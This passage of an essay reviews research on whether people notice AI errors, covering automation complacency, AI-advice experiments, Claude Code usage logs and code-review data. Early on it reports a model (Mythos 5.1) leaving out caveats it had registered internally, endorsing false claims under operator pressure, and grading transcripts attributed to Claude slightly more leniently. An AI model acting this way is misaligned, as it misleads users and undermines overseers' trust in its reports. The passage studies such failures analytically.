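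In other cases, the model detects a problem but doesn't tell the user. Anthropic examined transcripts it had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some of them, the model internally treated a caveat as important but left it out of its response. Because these transcripts were selected, they don't show how common this is.

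Anthropic also used 904 prompts to test whether Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. It did so more often than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview, mainly when the operator's instructions steered it towards a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claim as false in its written reasoning but went along with it in its answer because the request seemed harmless.

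Better scoring could train a model to report doubts it already registers, but it can't help when the model misreads something without registering the mistake. Showing users the model's reasoning might reveal some of the suppressed doubts, but this is an incomplete remedy because the reasoning can be hard to follow or conflict with the answer. Anthropic found slightly more such reasoning in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5.

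Tool failures are easier to handle because the failing software usually produces its own error message. A vendor could show the manager "3 of 40 files did not open" directly instead of relying on the model to report it.

### Checks that do not depend on the model

The lease is the clearest independent check because the assistant did not write it. A citation is less reliable because, although a user can catch an invented tribunal decision by looking it up, they have to read a real one to find out whether it supports the assistant's point.

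Giving the model a search tool differs from checking its sources. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing, and that search may not help with miscalculations.

Asking a second AI system sometimes reveals a warning sign that the first system's answer lacks. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles from three different years, none of them right. Anyone who asked two of these systems would have known that at least one was wrong.

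Systems can also share a fault. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3 at counting the Ds. One likely reason is that language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word step by step before answering, counted the Ds reliably. Models that learned the same false statement from their training text may also all repeat it. A second system is therefore more useful if it works differently.

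The time calculation for routine letters shows how much it matters whether two systems' errors are independent. Suppose each system gets 20 of the 1,000 summaries wrong, and the manager opens the lease only where they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 39 summaries and almost never err together. The checks and the rare missed error take about 236 minutes, compared with 1,105 when the manager relied on noticing signs and caught 60 per cent of errors. If the systems instead make the same mistake in 10 summaries, they disagree on only 20. The manager then misses half of each system's errors, and the total rises to 1,100 minutes, which removes nearly all of the saving.

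A model that grades another model's work may also be too lenient. Mythos 5.1 showed a small bias of this kind. It scored a transcript of bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more favourably when Anthropic said the transcript came from Claude than when Anthropic attributed it to another developer's model.

A manager who asked a second system about every summary would be actively searching for errors. But a vendor could run the comparison automatically and mark only the summaries on which the systems disagree, so the manager would notice the marks during ordinary reading. The manager might then read unmarked summaries less carefully, including any in which both systems had made the same mistake.

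## Controlled experiments: whether people notice faults they are not looking for

A warning sign helps the property manager only if it catches their attention while they are thinking about the letter. Psychologists studied this problem in people supervising automatic equipment long before chatbots existed, and they now study it with language models too. In some experiments, researchers tell participants to watch for failures, which tests instructed checking. In others, they plant wrong answers without mentioning them, which tests unprompted noticing. Hauswald's proposal depends on unprompted noticing, because a user who trusts a system isn't watching for its failures.

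### Supervising automatic equipment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to catch themselves. Depending on the condition, its reliability either stayed constant, at a low or high level, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

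After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant condition were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures. Yet when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could recognise failures but often missed them when they also had to manage steering and fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

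These participants were told to monitor, so the experiment tested instructed checking. It still raises a problem for Levy's claim that background processes register warning signs while a person trusts. A manager writing letters is also busy with something else, and nobody has told them to monitor the assistant. The comparison isn't exact, because steering draws attention away from the aircraft's systems, whereas the manager has to read the summary to write the letter, so a fault in the text may be easier to notice than one on a neglected gauge.

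The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed fault doesn't by itself show complacency. People with several tasks can't watch everything, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and the best use of an operator's time is to glance at that gauge every 30 seconds. An operator who does this will miss two-thirds of the faults without doing anything wrong. On this view, people are complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would, so experimenters have to measure how often people look and calculate how often they should.

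The objection weakens the evidence from the flight simulation. An optimal observer might well look more often at a routine whose reliability keeps changing, because its recent record is a poor guide to the next ten minutes. The better performance in that condition therefore doesn't show that the other participants looked too seldom. The objection is less convincing when reliability stays low, since frequent failures are a good reason to keep looking.

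Likewise, if the property manager doesn't open the leases because checking them isn't worth the effort, the manager will miss errors without being complacent. Whether the manager was complacent affects how much blame they deserve, but the tenant is given the wrong date in both cases.

### Searching for rare faults

Faults tend to be harder to catch when they are rare. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Although the participants' job was to monitor the feeds, only 34 per cent caught the miss, while 67 per cent caught the false alarm.

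One likely reason for the difference is that a false alarm gives people something to examine and a miss does not. If an AI assistant summarizing a lease invents a clause that lets the tenant leave early, the manager may remember that this landlord never agrees to such clauses. But if the assistant leaves out a real early-exit clause, nothing in the summary prompts the manager to suspect an error.

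Participants who overlooked the failures came to trust the system more, and those who caught them came to trust it less. Each group responded sensibly to what it had seen, but as a result trust grows among the people who are missing errors.

The eye tracker showed that people who caught the failures had looked at the central feed longer and returned to it more often. Foroughi and colleagues did not assign people to look more or less, so looking may have helped them catch the failures, or something odd may have already drawn their gaze.

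Attention also fades during monotonous monitoring work, so people detect fewer rare events as the session goes on. Researchers have observed this in train operation, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that even people who are searching images for an object miss it more often when it seldom appears, which is a concern for screening baggage for weapons.

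This research is a reason to qualify the advice to verify everything. As an assistant's errors become rarer, the person checking it may get worse at finding those that remain. If the manager's checks caught only 34 per cent of the errors in letters that end a tenancy, checking all 1,000 summaries would take up 18,200 minutes in total, not much less than the 20,000 for never checking. The manager should catch more than that, because comparing a date with a lease is easier than watching three feeds. But they have to find the date in the lease each time, and after two hundred matches anyone is tempted just to glance at the page.

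### Contradictions in plain view

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, came close to testing whether people notice a contradiction that nobody has mentioned. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from "Theta", a fictional language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know that and never learned which answers were correct. The responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

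Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. The explanations were shorter than 180 words and required no special knowledge, so Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot the contradictions.

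Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have put off about one in six people who would otherwise have accepted the answer. That estimate is uncertain because the contradictions arose naturally in three questions, and other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

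The experiment also made contradictions easier to notice than they are at work. Nobody told participants to look for them, but they had to decide whether each answer was correct and rate how well Theta had justified it. A manager who only wants a date for a letter has less reason to compare sentences. Even in the experiment, participants rated the justification in contradictory explanations 5.1 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 for consistent ones.

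Some participants relied on signs that didn't indicate whether an answer was right. In comments, 29 said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no sources, and 28 when it gave no explanation. One called the missing links "a red flag". But Kim and colleagues had attached sources and explanations to right and wrong answers alike, so answers without them were no more likely to be wrong.

Explanations had the opposite effect, reassuring people whether or not the answer was right. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. With an explanation, participants also wanted to ask a follow-up question in only 28 per cent of cases, down from 65 per cent. A user who has no further questions is unlikely to discover that the system would answer them inconsistently.

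Links to sources were more useful. When answers came without an explanation, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and raised acceptance of correct ones. Part of this benefit probably came from active checking, which differs from noticing a fault while reading, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked reached the correct answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click them.

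### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave left participants free to ignore the AI. Their first study used seven items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

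Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could ask a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short rationale. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

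People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. With access to the chatbot, participants got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. Access also raised their average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of faulty answers increased.

This experiment tests whether people notice faults without being prompted. Anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball will find the mistake, but doing that sum is already a small check for errors. Many people would also have given the same wrong answers without help, so not every participant who agreed with the chatbot was deferring to it. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm than the 79.8 per cent figure, because it compares people who could ask the chatbot with people who couldn't.

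Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They accept that this can be sensible when the system is better than the user. In their study, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow faulty answers. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so agreeing with the chatbot may also have increased people's trust.

A conversation might reveal more than a single answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an "advisor". The advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and it was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the last of these five questions, it always disagreed with the student. The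 students knew that the advisor might be wrong and were told to think critically, so they had a general prompt to check but no hint about where the errors were.

The first of four experiments involved 123 students. On the fifth question, the advisor persuaded them 82 per cent of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76 per cent of the time when it argued for a true one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Jones and colleagues had chosen the fifth question from those each student was least sure about, and estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Even allowing for that, the advisor changed many minds, and nothing in the conversation helped students tell the false arguments from the true ones.

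The table shows how often participants rejected wrong and correct answers in these experiments. The two columns roughly correspond to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, with explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, with sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
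| Kim and colleagues, with both | 23.1% | 20.1% |
| Shaw and Nave, when consulted | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Jones and colleagues, fifth question | 18% | 24% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which explains why participants rejected so many of Theta's correct answers. Participants rejected Theta's wrong answers more often than its correct ones only when Theta gave sources. Shaw and Nave's participants were the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Even at their rates, a manager who opened the lease only when in doubt would spend about 1,974 minutes on 1,000 routine summaries, including time lost to missed errors, compared with 2,000 minutes for a manager who never checked.

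Those rates don't carry over directly to leases. A lease that ends before it begins is easier to recognize as wrong than a tempting answer to a puzzle, so the manager will probably catch impossible dates at a higher rate, but not plausible errors in notice periods.

### Not noticing and not acting

Doubting an answer also differs from rejecting it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate three things that experiments often conflate: whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. People can suspect an error and still follow the answer, or check the answer and miss the error. Nearly all the studies reviewed in the paper measured the effect on decisions, but few measured suspicion.

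Because of this gap, it isn't clear why participants accepted four in five faulty answers. Most of them may never have noticed a problem, or many may have felt a doubt and decided that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. The vendor could help a manager who misses the impossible dates by making such conflicts more visible, but that won't help if the manager notices the dates and sends the letter anyway.

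Experiments could separate readiness to doubt from searching for errors by recording what people read and asking them afterwards what struck them as odd. Some studies in the review come closer to this. In one, researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a model's responses while participants summarised articles and planned trips, then recorded how often participants copied text or went back to the model. Such measures can show whether someone looked again before deciding.

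Blanchard and colleagues also report that people in cooperative conversation seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. This favours Michaelian's view that people accept claims by default over Sperber and colleagues' view that people are constantly vigilant in the background. But unconscious vigilance may not show up in what people report, so the finding isn't conclusive.

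### Feedback, warnings and money

People learn to doubt a bad advisor if they find out when it was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. One group had an advisor that always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who disagreed with it, the advisor persuaded 56 per cent in the first conversation but only 35 per cent in the fourth. For an advisor that was always right, the figure rose from 80 to 95 per cent.

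The second experiment did not show its 128 students the correct answers. Jones and colleagues predicted that over four conversations the students would still pick up indirect signs, such as an advisor contradicting itself or denying something the students were sure of, but found no such effect. Across the experiments, people with feedback relied on the helpful advisor 67 per cent of the time and on the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent.

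This is awkward for Hauswald's proposal, because the students were in a better position than most users. They had a warning, an instruction to think critically and an advisor that was always wrong, yet their willingness to doubt didn't make them rely on it less than on a good advisor. The advisor had instructions to be persuasive, and a lease assistant normally has none. But the lease assistant's errors are rarer, and the manager, like the students, often works without feedback.

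General warnings seem to have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students followed a chatbot's diagnostic advice about as much with the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In another experiment, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical about AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

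Information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a study of three kinds of task, descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately. A warning that the assistant often misreads handwritten leases would be more useful to the property manager than a warning that it makes mistakes, because the first identifies a few summaries to check. But the evidence is still thin, and it concerns whether people find faults when told where to look more than whether they notice them unprompted.

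A warning can also come from the answer itself. In a 2024 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, people looked up medical questions with an AI search engine that expressed uncertainty either in the first person or impersonally. Kim and colleagues summarise this line of research by reporting that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately and others don't. The wording also has to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. In another study in the review, bringing a model's explanations into line with its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how often the model was right. Experiments with hedged answers test whether people respond to a visible sign, which is easier than recognising a contradiction that nobody has marked.

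Money partly changes how people respond to faulty AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which the advice was usually wrong and participants could always decline to answer. When no money was at stake, people with AI access answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, and they were about two and a half times as confident. Some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out.

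When accuracy affected their pay, participants became more willing to decline to answer. The researchers concluded that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability. If so, the manager might doubt more summaries if they stood to lose something from a mistake. The experiment suggests that a fluent answer makes people reluctant to go without one. It is evidence about suspending trust more than about noticing errors, since admitting ignorance is one way of withholding acceptance.

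In their third study, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and gave them immediate feedback. Performance changed, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy, as it did under time pressure in their second study. Because participants received both payment and feedback, the study can't show how much effect either would have alone.

### How far doubt spreads after an error

A user who notices one fault still has to decide what else to doubt. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, sixteen people talked through their thoughts while using ChatGPT in June 2024, and they responded to faults in different ways. One lost some trust in the system after it answered simple questions inconsistently, saying, "I don't trust it as much". Another noticed that it had changed the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, questioned that answer, and checked individual facts over three more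 rounds of questions before reaching the right answer.

Larger experiments show that trust can fall after people notice an error, but not whether the loss of trust spreads to other kinds of task. Foroughi and colleagues recorded a drop in trust among people who caught the automation's failures, but participants used the system for only one kind of task. Jones and colleagues asked about several subjects, but the unhelpful advisor was wrong about all of them, so a general loss of trust was the right response. To test this, researchers would need an assistant that is reliable on dates but unreliable on sums. They could then see whether people who caught a wrong total also stopped accepting the dates.

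Some evidence suggests that people fail to doubt an advisor when doubt would be most useful. After four wrong answers from the unhelpful advisor, each followed by a correction, students still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61 per cent of the time. The rate had been 35 per cent in the fourth conversation, and it probably rose because students were much less sure of their own answers to the fifth question. People can resist a bad advisor when they have a firm view of their own, but without one they may rely on the advisor even when they know its record. A manager who has learned that the assistant gets the law wrong might reject its note on a familiar rule but accept its note on an obscure one.

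Participants also struggled to work out the cause of the errors. Students with the unhelpful advisor rated the chance that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that it had instructions to mislead them at 5.9. The cause affects how much of the advisor's other advice they should doubt. An advisor that misunderstands physics may still be right about probability, but one that is trying to mislead can't be relied on for either.

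Jones and colleagues note that earlier research found people sometimes trust computers less than would be rational, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and sometimes more. If the manager stops using the assistant after one swapped date, they may go back to summarising leases by hand and make more mistakes than with the assistant.

### Short sessions and long use

Kim and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes, and Jones and colleagues' conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. In the flight simulation, constant reliability took about 20 minutes to impair people's monitoring. Shorter experiments could miss the decline in attention that matters most to someone who has used the same assistant for a year.

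The short experiments may also make people look less alert than they are. Participants answered questions about unfamiliar subjects, usually without being allowed to look anything up, and most had little to lose from a mistake. A property manager who knows what a normal lease looks like, and may remember the tenant, could notice a strange rent at once. An accountant might likewise notice a strange total that a psychology student would accept.

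Error rates differ even more. About half of the answers were wrong in both Kim and colleagues' experiment and Shaw and Nave's, which used models from 2024. Today's systems make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. More frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so users of a better system may catch a smaller share of its errors, as the research on rare targets suggests. In this respect, the manager is more like the people who watched near-perfect automation than the people who answered quizzes with a chatbot, although the people watching automation knew that monitoring was their job.

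A closer test would ask property managers to write letters from AI summaries for several weeks. The researchers would plant impossible dates in a few of the summaries, ask one group to check for errors, and say nothing about accuracy to the other. They could compare how many faults each group caught in the first and last weeks, and how many correct summaries each group stopped to question. The tenants would have to be invented, because a real tenant could lose their home if a manager missed an error.

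## Usage records and surveys: how people check AI in ordinary work

AI companies already hold records that resemble a long trial of this kind, because they log how customers use their systems over many months, with no experimenter telling anyone to be careful. These logs rarely show whether an output was wrong, and they miss any check a user made outside the product, such as opening a lease in another window. Surveys can cover those checks, but the answers depend on what people believe they do.

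### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's instructions. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, such as editing a file. Users can turn off these requests. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

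People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users.

This pattern would fit a disposition to doubt. Users who trust the agent in Nguyen's sense stop asking whether each action is right, so they stop approving actions one at a time. If their trust were blind, they should also interrupt less. They interrupt more, perhaps because they have learned from experience which signs matter. Bratman's theory requires this kind of habit.

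But the rise in interruptions would fit an active search for errors just as well. Anthropic takes it as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". A programmer who watches the screen for mistakes may interrupt as often as one who glances up and notices an error message, and the log looks the same in both cases. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many users may simply be watching while they wait.

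The interruption rate also counts hits and false alarms together. If 10 turns in 100 contain a fault and the user interrupts nine times, the user may have caught nine faults, or may have stopped nine turns that had no fault and missed all 10 that did.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with faults. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). If these shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3 per cent of turns.

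Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. These users may also have worked differently from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before that point.

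Some of the rise in interruptions may reflect a change in how users express doubt. A new user who refuses an agent's request for permission is also expressing doubt, but the refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Users may also turn off permission requests because they are tired of them. The software developer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found it demanding to supervise agents, even when their workload had fallen.

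The table gives a comparison that would help to test each explanation.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Readiness to doubt | Interruptions after a visible fault and after a sound step |
| Harder tasks | New and experienced users on tasks of equal difficulty |
| Different users | The same people in their first and fifth months |
| Doubt moved from approvals to interruptions | Refusals and interruptions added together |
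| Other reasons for interrupting | Interruptions to correct a fault, counted alone |

Data from Anthropic's staff are relevant to the first explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people stepping in mainly when something goes wrong, though the staff may also have become less attentive.

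Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so outside evidence is valuable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them from Claude Code, from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, but for about 46 per cent of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished. Interruptions are therefore a small part of the doubt that these programmers express.

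The two studies differ on how often the agent itself raises a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it did so in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Their volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of the difference.

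Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when the users wrote it themselves. Yet when Baumann and colleagues scanned the finished code for known security weaknesses, they found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly everything, and 0.12 where people had written it all. The projects may have differed in other ways. But a security hole, unlike a crash, usually gives no sign in ordinary use, so people can push back often and still miss it.

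### Questions and fact-checks in conversation

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the Claude chatbot, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. It tracks whether users did any of 11 things that Anthropic associates with skilled use. About 12 per cent of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

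In those conversations, users gave more direction and evaluated less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished. The property manager, for example, might question a summary less if it were already laid out as a letter than if the same dates appeared in a chat window. Anthropic's two rival explanations are that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app, and that users may test an artifact elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

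Less revision doesn't explain why users questioned artifacts less, because conversations that produced artifacts were 9.7 percentage points more likely to include revision. Revision normally goes with more evaluation. Users who refined Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't.

That ratio partly reflects how Anthropic counted. A behaviour counts as present if it occurs at least once, so a longer conversation gives it more chances to appear. If users had a 2 per cent chance of questioning Claude's reasoning in each message, they would do so in about 6 per cent of three-message conversations and 26 per cent of fifteen-message ones.

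The index therefore gives only weak support to the idea that polished output makes people less vigilant. The drop in fact-checking is about four conversations in a hundred, and the index can't show how many of the unchecked artifacts contained errors.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had AI models judge the answers in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found some kind of failure in 63 per cent. In 79 per cent of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

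Users may have noticed some of the 79 per cent of failures where they gave no sign of it. A property manager who spotted an impossible date, closed the chat and opened the lease would count as having given no sign. Most of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply, so they couldn't include a complaint about the reply. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in 50 per cent of failures.

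ChatGPT has also improved a great deal since then. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions and found far fewer failures, though the AI judge still classed most of the remaining ones as invisible. No user saw the new answers, so the follow-up can't show whether people would have noticed those failures.

Skilled users seem more likely to react when the AI fails. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a later sample, running to July 2025, and had an AI model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. The most skilled users visibly reacted to 59 per cent of failures, compared with 12 per cent for the least skilled. They also attempted harder tasks and met failures in more of their conversations (64 per cent, against 24 per cent for the least skilled). Even so, failures with no visible reaction from the user occurred in only about 14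 per cent of the most skilled users' conversations, compared with about 21 per cent for the least skilled.

This result is partly circular, because the model's skill rating included how critically users assessed answers. People who object to errors will get a higher rating and also have more visible failures. The study is stronger evidence that some users regularly challenge a chatbot than that teaching others to do so would help them catch more errors.

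### Twice the output and less human review

Software companies can see which code changes they later had to undo, information that chatbot logs lack. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its programmers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company supplied the data, but none of its employees took part in the analysis. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them.

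Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

If every error led to a reversal, this would show that the company doubled its output without becoming more careless. But people reverse a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 5 per cent of changes are faulty, programmers notice 40 per cent of the faults, and they reverse half of the changes in which they notice one. They will reverse 1 per cent of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 10 per cent but programmers notice only 20 per cent of the faults, they will still reverse 1 per cent.

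He and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reversals misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. The data also end in April 2026, which left little time for faults in the newest code to be discovered.

Bug fixes are harder to interpret. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. However, in the two weeks after adding an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

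The company may well have become less likely to notice a fault before adopting a change. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, which may have made up for some of the loss, but an AI reviewer can miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

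Excessive trust in AI is probably not the main reason for the decline in human review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely as others to receive a human review and drew about 9 per cent more comments. A simpler explanation is that each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. People in the flight simulation likewise missed failures when they had other tasks.

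In open-source projects, too, trust may not be the reason people check AI-assisted work less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations and found that people usually reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who had contributed the pull requests, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for most of it.

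Software is also a favourable case for checking, because programmers can run code to see whether it works, and many errors make a test fail. There is no such test to catch the wrong notice period in a letter.

### What people say about their own checking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of tasks in which 319 people who work with information had used generative AI. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically, which included checking the output against other sources or their own expertise. Those more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability reported more.

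Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, note two further results from the survey. People who were confident that they could evaluate the AI's output reported more critical thinking, while general trust in AI made no significant difference. This fits Hauswald's view that people trust a system about particular matters, because people who were confident in the AI's ability to do the task at hand reported less critical thinking.

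The survey can't show that confidence causes people to check less. A manager who compares twenty summaries with their leases and finds no errors will become more confident and then stop checking, which may be reasonable. Lee and colleagues gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying a piece of code, so that they would recognise it in their own work. That probably made the answers more consistent, but it may have led some people to remember more checking than they did.

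The obstacles participants mentioned included time pressure, not realising that a task called for critical thought, and not knowing how to improve an answer in an unfamiliar field. The last is a problem for anyone who relies on warning signs, because people often use AI for help with subjects they don't know well.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They asked an open question about whether, why and how people checked AI results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always did. Another 24 per cent said they rarely or never checked. A quarter said they compared results with other sources.

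Only 11 per cent said that they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. The true share is probably higher, since the question didn't mention warning signs and people had to bring them up themselves. One respondent reads the answer first and, if anything "seems off", asks another person or looks it up. This way of checking is the closest any of these surveys comes to Hauswald's disposition, but Kelley and colleagues worry that people who wait for a suspicious result will miss errors that are hard to spot.

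Some other respondents said they had checked the answers at first but stopped as they came to trust them, much as the property manager stopped opening the leases. Others thought checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to save time.

The 75 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many outputs people check. The property manager, who opened the first few leases and none since, could truthfully report having checked at least sometimes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people given links to sources never clicked one. The two findings are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in fifty belongs to the 75 per cent but would probably not click a link in a short quiz.

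People may also exaggerate how often they check, since checking sounds responsible, but their reports can still be useful. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) tested a questionnaire about, among other things, how people verify AI outputs and their sources. People with higher scores verified more often, used a wider range of methods and were more accurate when they had to check facts. Such a questionnaire could help an employer find out which staff tend to be more careful, even if all of them overestimate how often they check.

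## Case reports: warning signs that were missed, noticed or overruled

Accident reports and court rulings often record what people saw just before a mistake, because investigators and judges question those involved and compare their answers with other evidence. Usage logs and surveys seldom include this information.

### A ship 17 miles off course

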